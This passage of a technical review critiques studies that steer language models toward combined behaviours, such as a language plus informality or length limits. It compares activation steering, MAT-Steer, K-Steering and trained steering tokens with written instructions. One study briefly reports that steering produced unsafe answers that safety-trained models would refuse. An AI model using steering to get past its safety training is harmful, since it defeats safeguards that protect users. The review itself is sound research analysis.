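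α = min(KL(p ‖ p⁺), 2)

Here p is the unsteered model's distribution over the most likely next tokens, p⁺ is the distribution with steering at strength 2, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Once the answer contains a few Italian words, the model tends to continue in Italian even without steering, so the two distributions are nearly the same and α falls towards zero. With two behaviours, each vector gets its own strength.

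Each combination paired a language (Italian, French, Spanish or Chinese) with either informal or unsafe answers. Scalena and colleagues used classifiers to score each behaviour separately and measured loss of fluency by perplexity, which is high when a model assigns the text a low probability. The baselines were the unsteered model, a prompt with four examples of the wanted behaviours, and three simpler schedules for steering strength, each at its best setting. In most cases, the dynamic method gave the best balance between control and fluency.

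The result for examples in the prompt is more informative for choosing a control method. The model copied the language of the examples but mostly not their informality or unsafe content, while the steering methods produced both behaviours, so steering beat the few-shot baseline. But Scalena and colleagues didn't test the instruction "Answer informally in Italian", which states directly which features the answer should have. That instruction might well have matched steering for informal answers, but a similar one for unsafe answers might not have, because models with safety training often refuse such requests.

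The study covers only one model, which is now old. It reports a separate average for each behaviour, but not the share of answers that were both Italian and informal.

### Steering beside a written instruction

Stolfo and colleagues come closest to the comparison a developer needs. They used constraints that a program can check and tested each in four conditions: with or without the written instruction, and with or without steering. The models were Phi-3 Mini, Gemma 2 at 2 and 9 billion weights, and Mistral 7B. For format constraints, which in their grouping include language and letter case, they used 163 IFEval prompts and IFEval's loose scoring.

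| Condition | Format constraints met |
|---|---|
| No instruction, no steering | About 10 per cent |
| Steering alone | About 30 per cent |
| Instruction alone | 60 to 90 per cent, depending on the model |
| Instruction and steering | Noticeably higher than instruction alone on two of the four models |

In Stolfo and colleagues' experiments, steering alone roughly triples the success rate of the uncontrolled model, but reaches at most half the rate achieved with a written instruction. Without the instruction baseline, readers would have seen only the improvement over the uncontrolled model.

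Letter case is an exception. Phi-3 and the smaller Gemma model met the lower-case and all-capitals constraints more often with steering alone than with the instruction. Some of this gain may come from worse text, because a repetitive answer can still pass the letter-case check. In one all-capitals example, the steered model kept repeating a few sentences about a film villain's redemption, and the quality score fell from 1 to 0.4.

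Steering did worst on constraints that contain a specific detail. For example, some prompts require the answer to end with a given sentence, which differs from prompt to prompt. A vector averaged over many such prompts retains little of any one sentence, while a written instruction includes it. When the answer had to include a title in double angle brackets, steering sometimes made the model print a row of brackets and little else.

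When the prompt already contained the instruction, Stolfo and colleagues added steering only if it had improved accuracy on separate validation prompts. They also chose the layer for each constraint by its accuracy on validation prompts. Steering did not improve accuracy for the German instruction on any of the four models, so they left it off, but they kept it on for lower case in three models. A developer following their procedure in the penguin task would therefore write out all three instructions and probably add a vector for lower case but none for German.

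This procedure limits the harm that steering can do, but it isn't very precise. With only 8 validation prompts per format constraint, a single answer changed the measured accuracy by 12.5 points, so the chosen layer could easily have scored best by luck. The final test used other prompts, so this luck doesn't inflate the reported scores. A larger validation set might have led to better choices and a larger gain from steering. But nobody tuned the wording of the instructions, and the gain might be smaller with a better prompt.

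The results for length look stronger. When the instruction set a maximum of one, two, three, four or five sentences, adding a brevity vector improved compliance at every limit. An upper limit is an easy target for such a vector because any answer that is short enough passes. In an appendix, Stolfo and colleagues tested vectors for exact sentence counts, a harder target. Adding these vectors to the instruction gave a statistically significant improvement for four of the five counts.

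GPT-4o wrote up to five yes-or-no questions about each request and answered them for each response, to test whether steering harmed the content. Adding steering to a written instruction lowered the average quality score slightly on three of the four models. Steering without the instruction lowered it somewhat more, by about as much as adding the instruction did. The average doesn't reflect how bad some failures were, such as an answer that listed Kentucky, Missouri and Mississippi among the thirteen original American colonies.

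Stolfo and colleagues tested combinations on a much smaller scale, using only Phi-3 and two pairings: a format with a length limit, and lower case with a forbidden word. They added each vector at the layer where it had worked best alone. They report that steering improved compliance with both constraints in each pairing, which is evidence that two vectors can work in the same model at once. But average compliance with each constraint can rise without more responses meeting both, although joint accuracy probably rose too. They didn't test three constraints together, and they expect problems when constraints conflict.

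### MAT-Steer

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, address interference directly. Their method, MAT-Steer, trains one vector θₜ for each behaviour t, together with a gate that decides how much of the vector each token of the question receives:

a′ = a + Σ Gₜ(a) θₜ,  Gₜ(a) = σ(wₜ·a + bₜ)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In a question about how immigration has "harmed" the job market, the gate for the bias vector should open at "harmed" and stay nearly closed at "the". The method then rescales a′ to the length of the original activation.

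Training moves the activations of bad answers towards those of good ones. It compares whole distributions, not just their averages, so it doesn't need a good and a bad answer to the same question. To reduce unwanted effects, it penalises opening gates on text that is already good, opening many gates at once, and overlap between vectors. Radevski and colleagues object that, because of the overlap penalty, a developer who adds a behaviour has to compute all the vectors again.

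The main test used Llama-3.1-8B and three sets of multiple-choice questions: TruthfulQA for truthfulness, Toxigen for toxicity and BBQ for social bias. The most relevant results, in per cent, were:

| Method | TruthfulQA | Toxigen | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 49.9 | 48.1 | 51.8 |
| Examples in the prompt | 55.3 | 51.3 | 56.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.0 | 55.5 | 57.3 |
| DPO | 56.1 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
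| Merged adapters | 53.3 | 54.7 | 55.4 |
| LITO, an earlier steering method | 58.6 | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| MAT-Steer | 61.9 | 57.6 | 60.3 |

MAT-Steer leads the next best method by 1.7 to 3.3 points, but by only 0.9 to 1.6 points on the chat version of the model, which is closer to what developers use.

All three vectors are available during each test, but each question tests only one behaviour. The results therefore show that a single set of vectors can improve scores on three separate tests. They don't measure composition in the sense used here, because they don't show whether any one answer is truthful, unbiased and inoffensive at once.

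A second test, on the HelpSteer dataset, comes closer. GPT-4o rated each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the answer with the higher average won. MAT-Steer won 67.6 per cent of comparisons against in-context examples, 59.8 per cent against supervised fine-tuning and 55.8 per cent against LITO. But with an average, a high rating on one quality can make up for a low rating on another. An answer rated 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4 averages 3.4 and beats one rated 4, 4, 4, 2 and 2, which averages 3.2 even though it is more helpful, correct and coherent. Higher verbosity also raises the average, so a method could win partly by writing longer answers.

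None of the comparisons included a written request for the behaviours. Nguyen and colleagues state that they used no system instruction on these four datasets and gave the model only the questions. They describe the in-context examples as a test of "whether prompt engineering alone can yield improvements", but examples are only one kind of prompt. A few truthful answers don't make it clear to the model that truthfulness is what they have in common, as the informal Italian examples showed for another behaviour. An instruction such as "Answer truthfully and don't rely on stereotypes" would make the request explicit and add only a few words to the prompt.

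A fine-tuning baseline can't replace a prompt baseline. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on good answers only, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Comparing a method with either doesn't show whether training was needed. The method may beat fine-tuning and still lose to a prompt, since fine-tuning itself lost to the prompt on the larger model tested in AxBench.

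The fine-tuning baselines may also have been weak. Nguyen and colleagues trained their adapters with a learning rate of 0.000005, which is low for LoRA, and for only 10 "iterations". They tried 121 combinations of MAT-Steer's two penalty weights, with 11 values for each. They did take some care with the comparison, giving every method the same training data and choosing settings for several of the baselines on validation questions.

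The plain instruction would have been less useful on the main model, Llama-3.1-8B, because it is a base model and may not obey requests, but that doesn't apply to the chat model. Testing the instruction together with steering would also have been easy, since Nguyen and colleagues combined steering with a prompt containing examples. Adding MAT-Steer to that prompt raised the TruthfulQA, Toxigen and BBQ scores by about 7 points each. The combination beat MAT-Steer alone by less than a point on TruthfulQA and Toxigen and by 3.2 points on BBQ.

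Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues could not find settings that made MAT-Steer work in their own study, though they say this doesn't show that the method is ineffective. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) tried to replicate the MAT-Steer study on the same three datasets with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Unsteered, the model scored 89.0 per cent on Toxigen, which left little room for improvement. Nguyen and colleagues had measured 50.0 per cent for the unsteered chat model. The 39-point gap suggests that the two studies scored the dataset differently, so these results are not evidence that an unsteered model beats MAT-Steer. The gap also shows how much the apparent room for improvement depends on the test set-up.

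### K-Steering

Most of the methods so far add up vectors. Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, instead train a single small neural network to recognise behaviours from the model's activations. To steer, they compute how the activation would have to change for this classifier to see more of the wanted behaviours and less of the unwanted ones:

a′ = a − α∇L(a)

The loss L is low when the classifier gives high scores to the wanted behaviours, and ∇L is the direction in which L rises fastest. Because this direction depends on the current activation, steering towards two tones at once can change the activation differently from adding together the changes for each tone.

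Oozeer and colleagues considered earlier datasets unsuitable because each question tested only one behaviour, as in MAT-Steer's main test. They built two new datasets, ToneBank (six conversational tones) and DebateMix (ten rhetorical styles), and steered three models towards one, two or three of these tones or styles at a time. In the main comparison, they compared K-Steering with the unsteered model, an average of ordinary steering vectors (Contrastive Activation Addition), and Deep Causal Transcoding, which learns 256 vectors and picks those that best match the wanted behaviours. K-Steering did best in every setting except one, where it tied.

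Every steering method was tuned the same way, using a binary search for each combination to find the greatest strength at which an LLM judge still considered the text coherent.

The scoring is less convincing. The main score comes from a second classifier, which reads the model's last layer and has the same design as the one K-Steering uses to steer. A method that optimises for one classifier may have an advantage when a similar one scores it, even if a reader would notice no difference. As a check, Oozeer and colleagues gave an LLM judge the texts from the combinations with the largest gap between K-Steering and the averaged vectors. The judge agreed with the classifier in 10 of 15 cases. This is weak support for the score, because a judge that chose between the two methods at random would agree at least that often about 15 per cent of the time.

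The classifier also seems unable to distinguish a mixture of tones from a single tone. Its probabilities for the tones add up to 1. If the score is the average over the wanted tones, as it is when Oozeer and colleagues select a layer, an answer rated 0.9 for one wanted tone and 0 for the other gets the same score as an answer rated 0.45 for each.

Oozeer and colleagues could easily have added written instructions as a baseline. They had already prompted the models to answer in each tone to make the ordinary steering vectors, so they could have scored those answers as a baseline for single tones. For combinations, they could have put two or three tone descriptions in one prompt.

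### The baselines side by side

The table covers the four studies that compared their own method with something else on combinations.

| Study | How behaviours combine | Behaviours combined | Compared with | Written instruction tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalena and colleagues | Vectors added, with a new strength for each token | A language with informal or unsafe answers | No control, four examples, simpler steering schedules | No |
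| Stolfo and colleagues | Each vector at its own layer | A format with a length limit, lower case with a forbidden word | No steering | Yes, for single constraints |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Vectors added, with a gate for each | Truthfulness, toxicity and bias, or five qualities of an answer | No control, examples, SFT, DPO, two adapter methods, four steering methods | No |
| Oozeer and colleagues | One classifier for all behaviours | Two or three tones or debating styles | No control, averaged vectors, Deep Causal Transcoding | Not in the main comparison |

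### What a missing baseline can hide

A steering method can improve greatly on no control and still do worse than a sentence in the prompt. Stolfo and colleagues show this for single format constraints, where steering alone reached about 30 per cent and the instruction at least 60. This may also be true of Dynamic Activation Composition, MAT-Steer and K-Steering, but the format result can't simply be applied to them. They steer towards tone, honesty and safety, where a vector may help more than it does with a JSON format. Still, in AxBench a prompt also beat simple steering vectors by a wide margin on topics, which makes this a serious possibility.

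Even Stolfo and colleagues' result doesn't show whether instructions or steering work better for combinations of constraints. Harada and colleagues found that written instructions also become harder to follow as their number grows, so an instruction that beats steering on each constraint alone could lose its lead when the user wants three at once. Finding out whether it does requires testing both methods on the same combinations.

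As with written constraints, detecting interference between steered behaviours requires testing each vector alone as well as in combination. Suppose steering with one vector for short answers and another for German produces short German answers 40 per cent of the time. Each vector might work about 63 per cent of the time and not affect the other, or each might work 90 per cent of the time alone but disturb the other when both are active. A developer would look for better vectors in the first case and for a better way of combining them in the second.

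There is direct evidence of interference. Van der Weij and colleagues found it when they merged vectors, and in Oozeer and colleagues' tests the average of three tone vectors did worse than no steering on one model. MAT-Steer seems less affected. When Nguyen and colleagues added a fourth dataset, of science questions, MAT-Steer's average on the original three fell by 0.3 points, compared with 2.7 for supervised fine-tuning. But the average for in-context examples fell by just 0.1, so steering has no clear advantage over prompting in this respect. Removing the penalty for overlapping vectors lowered MAT-Steer's TruthfulQA score from 61.9 to 59.7, which suggests that overlap does some harm.

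Finally, a result may hold for only one model. Stolfo and colleagues tested combinations only on Phi-3, and Scalena and colleagues used only Mistral 7B. In the single-constraint tests, adding steering to a format instruction clearly helped on two models but not on the other two, so testing either pair alone would have led to a different conclusion. The evidence for MAT-Steer and K-Steering is stronger because each did well on three models, though all of these models have 8 billion weights or fewer.

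*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem on a larger scale, testing three well-known steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. Many models didn't improve, and some got worse. None of the three was a method for combining behaviours, so the study doesn't show that MAT-Steer or K-Steering would fail on other models. But it does show that success on one model is poor evidence of success on another, so a developer would do well to test both the written instruction and the steering on the model they intend to use.

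## The steering-token study of 2026

In a study published at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026, Radevski and colleagues gave the unmodified model written instructions for the same combinations of behaviours on which they tested their steering tokens. Most earlier work had left out this comparison. They conclude that tokens combine behaviours better than instructions, merged adapters and activation steering do, and that tokens and instructions together do better still. In their January preprint, they claimed better control of several behaviours in general, but in the published abstract they limit the claim to verifiable constraints.

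### One token for each behaviour

A steering token is a single vector of the same length as the model's other input vectors (4,096 numbers for Qwen3-8B, the main test model). Radevski and colleagues start each vector at the average embedding of the words in its instruction, such as "Answer in German" for the German token. Training changes only this vector.

The model serves as its own teacher, a technique known as self-distillation. One copy, the teacher, reads the question x with the written instruction I_b. A second copy, the student, reads the question with the token b instead. Both then go through the same answer y and predict each of its tokens from the ones before. The loss measures how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's:

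L_dist = KL(P_teacher(y | x, I_b) ‖ P_student(y | x, b))

At a single position, the divergence is Σ p ln(p/q), where p is the teacher's probability for each possible next token and q is the student's. If the teacher gives 0.8 to a German word and 0.2 to an English one, while the student gives 0.5 to each, the divergence is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4, or about 0.19. It is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

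The training procedure divides both models' raw scores by a temperature of 10 before comparing them, which flattens the probabilities. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 become 0.61 and 0.39, so the student has to match the teacher's probabilities for less likely tokens as well as for the most likely one. Flattening also shrinks the gradients, so the procedure multiplies the loss by 10² to compensate.

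A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, wrote the answers to 50,000 prompts for each behaviour, with the instruction in one of ten wordings picked at random. The teacher therefore supplies probabilities for text that another model wrote.

This is a lot of training to replace a short sentence. If an example has 200 tokens, two passes through 50,000 examples come to 20 million tokens. If training on a token takes three times as much compute as reading one, then training one steering token, including the teacher's reading, takes about as much compute as reading 80 million tokens. The steering token saves perhaps six tokens per request, so recovering that compute would take about 13 million requests, not counting the larger model's work, and the case for steering tokens has to rest on accuracy.

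### A trained "and"

A model that has only been given these tokens one at a time may not respond correctly to two in a row. The second stage trains one more vector, the composition token, to go between them. The teacher receives the question with two written instructions, and the student receives the question followed by the first behaviour token, the composition token and the second behaviour token. The loss is the same as before. The behaviour tokens stay frozen at this stage, so training can't reduce the loss by changing what the "German" token means and has to find a composition token that works across many pairs.

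The composition token starts as a vector of zeros, and a second loss term discourages it from resembling any one behaviour:

L_orth = Σ_b (e_and · e_b / (‖e_and‖ ‖e_b‖))²

Each term is the squared cosine of the angle between the composition token e_and and a behaviour token e_b. It is 0 when the two are perpendicular and 1 when they point the same way. The sum covers only the behaviours used at this stage. The full loss is L = L_dist + λL_orth, with λ = 0.5.

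For the penguin task, the model would read the question, then the tokens for German, 10 to 50 words and lower case, with the composition token between each one and the next.

### The test

The behaviours fall into four categories:

- language: Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese or German
- length: 10–50, 50–70, 70–90 or 90–120 words
- letter case: lower case, upper case or title case
- structure: one to five sentences

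This list has 17 behaviours, although the paper reports 15, of which 11 were used to train the composition token and 4 were held out. The held-out behaviours, one from each category, are German, 70–90 words, title case and three sentences.

In this study, "held out" means only that the composition token was not trained with the four behaviours. Each behaviour still has its own steering token, trained on 50,000 examples like the others. A test on German with 10–50 words shows whether the composition token works with a steering token it wasn't trained with, but not how well the method handles a behaviour that had no training at all.

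The default training uses only pairs of behaviours, and the "seen" pairs are those same pairs. All triples are therefore new combinations. Radevski and colleagues call a triple "seen" if all three of its behaviours appeared in that training, so only the seen triples test new combinations of familiar behaviours. The penguin task counts as a held-out triple because it includes German.

If any behaviour can be combined with any other from a different category, the list gives 107 pairs, of which 45 include at least one held-out behaviour, and 295 triples, of which 167 do. Each combination has 1,000 test prompts, and the scores are averages over all orders. The model always picks its most probable next token and generates at most 256 tokens. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which wrote the training answers, also rates the passing answers from 1 to 5.

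### Results on Qwen3-8B

The table gives joint accuracy in per cent, and order variance in percentage points for pairs and triples. The merged adapters, LM-Steer and the summed vectors give the same result in any order, so they have no order variance.

| Method | Seen pairs | Held-out pairs | Seen triples | Held-out triples | Order variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 90.7 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 54.0 | 7.8 and 18.1 |
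| Steering tokens | 90.9 | 76.9 | 83.1 | 59.5 | 5.3 and 25.5 |
| Hybrid | 92.2 | 76.3 | 87.9 | 62.9 | 4.4 and 15.2 |
| Merged LoRA adapters | 81.5 | 44.8 | 58.4 | 17.6 | – |
| LM-Steer | 18.1 | 13.4 | 2.2 | 2.1 | – |
| Summed steering vectors | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | – |

Tokens and instructions are about equal on seen behaviours. On held-out ones, tokens lead by 5.1 points for pairs and 5.5 for triples. The hybrid is clearly best on triples, and on held-out pairs it is within a point of tokens alone. The passing answers from all three methods have an average quality of 4.9, so there is no visible loss of content. However, a score this close to the maximum leaves little room for differences to show.

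The error bars on these figures are 0.1 or 0.2 points, but the paper's tables differ by more than that. In a second table, the same instruction baseline scores 71.6 on held-out pairs and 52.1 on held-out triples, which would widen the tokens' lead on triples from 5.5 to 7.4 points. If the two runs used different wordings of the instructions, wording alone moved the average by nearly two points.

Order variance also differs between tables. In a second set of figures, it is 5.1 with two behaviours and 15.1 with three for instructions, 4.1 and 21.2 for tokens, and 4.4 and 12.4 for the hybrid. The text links the first set to held-out combinations, while an appendix labels the second as covering both groups, which may explain the difference. In both sets, tokens are a little less sensitive to order than instructions with two behaviours and more sensitive with three.

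### Why every method does worse on held-out behaviours

Scores fall from seen to held-out pairs by 14.0 points with steering tokens and by 18.9 points, from 90.7 to 71.8, with instructions. The instruction baseline uses plain requests such as "Answer in German" and involves no training on this split, so its fall measures how much harder the four held-out behaviours are. The fall for steering tokens is therefore not enough to show that they fail to generalise.

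The scores for single behaviours confirm this, since most of the drop from seen to held-out behaviours already appears when behaviours are tested one at a time. Given one written instruction, Qwen3-8B succeeds on 94.8 per cent of prompts for seen behaviours and 81.6 per cent for held-out ones. With steering tokens, it succeeds on 94.7 and 83.2 per cent.

Against that background, the tokens' 14.0-point fall looks good. If the composition token had merely memorised its training pairs, tokens should have lost more than instructions on new ones, and they lost less. A comparison of the same behaviour tokens with and without the composition token is cleaner still, because the difficulty of the behaviours is then the same on both sides:

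| How the tokens are joined | Seen pairs | Held-out pairs | Seen triples | Held-out triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placed side by side | 81.3 | 62.1 | 59.6 | 33.2 |
| Joined by the ordinary word "and" | 82.9 | 66.4 | 68.8 | 47.1 |
| Joined by the trained token | 90.9 | 76.9 | 83.1 | 59.5 |

The trained composition token adds 9.6 points on seen pairs and 14.8 on held-out ones, but it removes a larger share of the failures on seen pairs (about half) than on held-out ones (39 per cent). On either measure, much of the benefit carries over to behaviours the token was not trained on.

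Merged adapters fall by 36.7 points, from 81.5 to 44.8. Radevski and colleagues take this as a failure to generalise to new combinations, but the merged adapters never trained on any combination. The "seen" pairs were just as new to them, so the fall must have another cause. The adapters for the held-out behaviours may be weak on their own or interfere more when merged. Single-behaviour scores for the adapters would help to distinguish these explanations, but the study reports such scores only for instructions, tokens and the hybrid.

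### Where the lead over instructions comes from

The tokens are trained only to copy the effect of the written instruction, yet they outperform it. Single-behaviour scores account for a small part of this lead. If a seen and a held-out behaviour succeeded independently, those scores would predict 0.948 × 0.816 = 77.4 per cent for instructions and 0.947 × 0.832 = 78.8 per cent for tokens. The predicted lead is 1.4 points and the measured lead is 5.1, so most of the advantage appears when behaviours are combined.

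The smaller Qwen3-4B shows this pattern more clearly. Its tokens score slightly lower than instructions on single held-out behaviours (80.6 against 82.1 per cent) but 5.1 points higher on held-out triples. Llama3-8B shows the reverse, with tokens 2.0 points ahead of instructions on single held-out behaviours and slightly behind on combinations.

On Qwen3-14B and Llama3-8B, the two models with a breakdown by combination, many of the largest gains come from combinations that include title case, especially with a language or a length. Title case is in 14 of the 45 possible held-out pairs, so it strongly affects the average. Its written instructions also look the weakest of any behaviour's. The same ten templates serve all three letter cases, and they include "Make all letters {case_type}" and "Use only {case_type} letters in your answer". Both are clear for uppercase but make little sense for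 title case, which is a property of words. A developer would more likely write "Start every word with a capital letter".

Using ten wordings may itself favour the tokens. Suppose that, for some question, seven of the ten wordings lead the model to write in title case. The instruction baseline draws one wording at random, so it passes 70 per cent of the time. A token trained on all ten learns something like the average of their effects, and since the model always takes the most probable next token, that average might produce title case every time, like a majority vote among the wordings. If so, picking the best wording could recover much of the tokens' lead without any training.

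Radevski and colleagues append the instructions to the question and report the average result across different wordings. They test neither a tuned prompt nor a prompt with examples, so the study can't show how steering tokens compare with either. Adding three or four short answers in title case to the prompt would make an instruction to use title case much harder to misread.

The title-case check may also be unreliable, because French and Italian answers contain many apostrophes, which some title-case checkers mishandle. Such errors would lower every method's score, but perhaps not equally.

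### How secure the ablations are

To find out which parts of the training matter, Radevski and colleagues retrained the composition token for Qwen3-4B from different starting vectors, with and without the orthogonality penalty. The scores below are joint accuracy on held-out pairs, in per cent.

| Starting vector | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 66.9 | 69.1 |
| Embedding of "and" | 55.2 | 70.8 |
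| Average of the steering tokens | 58.4 | 64.4 |

The score is 49.7 without a composition token, and a trained one clearly helps from any starting point. All six versions score between 93 and 95 per cent on seen pairs, so a developer who tested only these pairs could not tell the versions apart.

The paper calls the penalty critical, which is true for two of the three starting points. For the third, the vector of zeros that the study uses, the penalty adds only 2.2 points. A further test varied λ for this version. The scores on held-out pairs were 67.6 with no penalty, 65.0 at λ = 0.25, 69.1 at 0.5 and 63.9 at 1.0. On held-out triples they were 59.8, 53.4, 60.7 and 51.3. If this version needed the penalty, it would be unlikely to score lower at half the usual λ than with no penalty. The differences look more like ordinary variation between training runs.

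The vector of zeros without a penalty appears in both tests, but its results differ. Accuracy is 66.9 in one table and 67.6 in the other, and order variance is 11.2 points in one and 5.3 in the other. The claim that the penalty makes tokens less sensitive to order relies on the 11.2 figure. The penalised version's variance is 6.2, slightly worse than 5.3.

Another retraining had a similarly surprising result. When the composition token for Qwen3-14B also learned from triples, its accuracy on held-out triples fell from 68.0 to 63.9 per cent. The paper takes this as a sign that pairs are enough to learn a general way of combining behaviours. That may be right, but a four-point drop after adding more relevant data could also be due to chance in training. The study gives one result per setting, and its error bars cover only the choice of test prompts. If retraining can move a score by several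 points, a 5.1-point lead on one model isn't reliable by itself, and the results on other models matter more than the error bars suggest.

Radevski and colleagues also examine where the trained vectors lie. The French token is closest to the word "French", and the length tokens are closest to digits such as "50" and "70". The composition token isn't close to any word. They think this supports the idea that the token has learned the function of combining. But the token started at zero and training penalised it for resembling the behaviour tokens, so it would probably have ended up away from them whatever it had learned. They concede that the distance was to be expected.

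The comparisons with and without the token are much better evidence that it does something useful, but they don't show what it does. It might combine behaviours, or it might only strengthen the tokens next to it. Adding it after a single behaviour token would be an easy way to test this.

### Seven other models

The study tested models from five families. The paper refers to seven models, but its tables contain eight. Each cell in this table gives the results for instructions, tokens and the hybrid, in that order.

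| Model | Held-out pairs | Held-out triples | Order variance, triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68.9 / 69.1 / 69.2 | 55.6 / 60.7 / 58.0 | 15.1 / 22.7 / 18.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.8 / 76.9 / 76.3 | 54.0 / 59.5 / 62.9 | 15.1 / 21.2 / 12.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.2 / 75.2 / 78.3 | 61.4 / 68.0 / 69.2 | 11.2 / 13.9 / 6.2 |
| Llama3-3B | 66.7 / 69.3 / 74.9 | 33.8 / 33.9 / 43.4 | 8.7 / 18.7 / 10.6 |
| Llama3-8B | 67.8 / 67.0 / 76.3 | 40.2 / 39.5 / 52.9 | 13.6 / 19.2 / 11.0 |
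| SmolLM3-3B | 53.2 / 53.2 / 53.5 | 32.5 / 35.5 / 37.2 | 14.5 / 35.9 / 17.1 |
| OLMo-7B | 56.8 / 56.9 / 60.9 | 30.9 / 28.4 / 37.5 | 7.3 / 12.3 / 6.4 |
| Gemma3-4B | 39.9 / 37.4 / 49.5 | 21.1 / 18.8 / 26.7 | 6.1 / 14.0 / 8.2 |

Tokens outperform instructions mainly on the three Qwen models, where they lead by an average of 2.8 points on pairs and 5.7 on triples. On the other five models, they trail by an average of 0.1 points on pairs and 0.5 on triples, which is a tie. They trail on both measures for Llama3-8B and Gemma3-4B, and on triples for OLMo-7B. The paper overstates this result when it says that tokens "largely outperform" instructions across architectures.

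Radevski and colleagues suggest that Qwen models are easier to steer, but the difference could also come from the training data. A larger Qwen model wrote all the answers, so the Qwen students trained on text much like their own, while the Llama and Gemma students learned to predict text in a style they wouldn't use. Training each family's tokens on answers from a larger member of the same family would show which explanation is right.

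The hybrid result is far more consistent. Adding tokens to the written instruction improves joint accuracy on both pairs and triples for all eight models, by an average of 5.2 and 7.3 points respectively. The gain on triples is largest for Llama3-8B, where accuracy rises from 40.2 to 52.9 per cent. With tokens alone, that model failed mainly on the 70–90 word range. It did well on that range with written instructions, and the hybrid had no such weakness. Among the Qwen models, the gain on triples is 2.4, 8.9 and 7.8 points for 4, 8 and 14 billion weights, so it doesn't shrink steadily with size. It is unknown whether the much larger models that companies now sell would show the same gain.

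The extra 5 to 7 points are the best case for steering tokens, but the training may not account for all of them, because the study has no control in which the prompt repeats the written instruction.

### Order, and a fourth behaviour

In all eight models, tokens are more sensitive to order than instructions are, across held-out and seen triples combined. On SmolLM3-3B, the best order beats the worst by an average of 35.9 points. This sensitivity lowers the accuracy of tokens when the study averages over all orders. With the best order for each combination, tokens beat instructions on held-out triples in all seven models for which the paper gives the figure. On Llama3-8B, tokens rise from 39.5 to 54.1 per cent and instructions from 40.2 to 48.2, so tokens go from slightly behind to nearly 6 points ahead. On Qwen3-14B, tokens alone reach 76.0 per cent and overtake the hybrid, which reaches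 72.9.

The study picks the order using the same answers it reports, so luck may add about two points to these scores. Even so, a developer who always needs the same three constraints would gain more from testing the orders with tokens than with instructions.

An appendix takes the test to four behaviours on Qwen3-14B. The fourth is JSON output with "answer" as its only key, which got a steering token of its own. The composition token stayed as it was, trained on pairs. (The paper's section on limitations still says that the study stops at three behaviours.)

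| Method | Three behaviours | Four behaviours | Order variance, three | Order variance, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 70.6 | 64.4 | 13.7 | 19.5 |
| Steering tokens | 76.3 | 53.5 | 14.1 | 60.0 |
| Hybrid | 78.0 | 67.5 | 7.0 | 25.5 |

Here the tokens lose their lead when a fourth behaviour is added. They drop 22.8 points, while instructions drop 6.2 and finish 10.9 points ahead. Radevski and colleagues call the tokens' drop contained and see strong evidence of a genuine composition operator. A token trained only on pairs does still work more than half the time with four behaviours, far more often than chance. But instructions are the better first choice for a developer who needs four constraints and can't control their order.

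An order variance of 60 points means that the same four tokens can succeed most of the time in one order and rarely in another. Testing more orders widens the range somewhat for any method, but the order variance for instructions is 19.5 across the same 24 orders. The hybrid remains the most accurate, but its lead over instructions falls from 7.4 points to 3.1.

If the letter-case checker read the whole output, the lower-case JSON key would make every answer in capitals fail. But that would lower the scores of all three methods equally, so it wouldn't explain why the scores for steering tokens fall so much further.

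### The retests of merged adapters, LM-Steer and steering vectors

The other three baselines do much worse than instructions, but given the settings the study used, this doesn't show that adapters and steering vectors can't combine behaviours.

The adapters had the same training data and schedule as the steering tokens. Each has rank 8 and changes only the model's feed-forward layers. Merging takes a weighted average, so with equal weights each adapter acts at half strength in a pair and a third in a triple. The composition token had a whole training stage on pairs, but merged adapters have not learned from combinations. It is fairer to compare them with steering tokens placed side by side, which have not either. On seen behaviours the two methods are nearly level, with adapters at 81.5 per cent and tokens at 81.3 on pairs, and adapters at 58.4 and tokens at 59.6 on triples. The tokens lead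 clearly only on held-out behaviours, by 17.3 points on pairs and 15.6 on triples.

No adapter in the study was trained on a combination of constraints. The study therefore shows that steering tokens beat one way of merging adapters, but not how they compare with fine-tuning.

LM-Steer, the method designed for loose preferences such as sentiment, multiplies the model's final activation by a trained matrix, stored as the product of two thin matrices P₁ and P₂. To combine behaviours a and b, the study adds the thin matrices before multiplying them:

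(P₁ᵃ + P₁ᵇ)(P₂ᵃ + P₂ᵇ) = P₁ᵃP₂ᵃ + P₁ᵇP₂ᵇ + P₁ᵃP₂ᵇ + P₁ᵇP₂ᵃ

The first two terms on the right are the trained transformations. The last two each combine a factor from one transformation with a factor from the other, and were never trained. With three behaviours, there are three trained terms and six mixed ones. Multiplying each transformation's factors together before adding the results would have avoided the mixed terms. If the code follows the printed formula, these terms may explain some of LM-Steer's failure. LM-Steer would probably have struggled with exact word ranges anyway, but its scores of 13.4 and 2.1 per cent on held-out pairs and triples are weak evidence about how well it combines behaviours.

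The January preprint left out ordinary steering vectors because Stolfo and colleagues had already shown that they work less well than instructions. The revised paper adds them, using Contrastive Activation Addition. It extracts all vectors from layer 10 and adds them at the same layer with a strength of 3.0 for every behaviour, chosen by performance on single behaviours in a small validation set. With these vectors, 0.5 per cent of answers pass on held-out pairs and 0.1 per cent on triples. The answers that pass average 1.1 out of 5 for quality, so most must be broken text that happened to satisfy the checkers.

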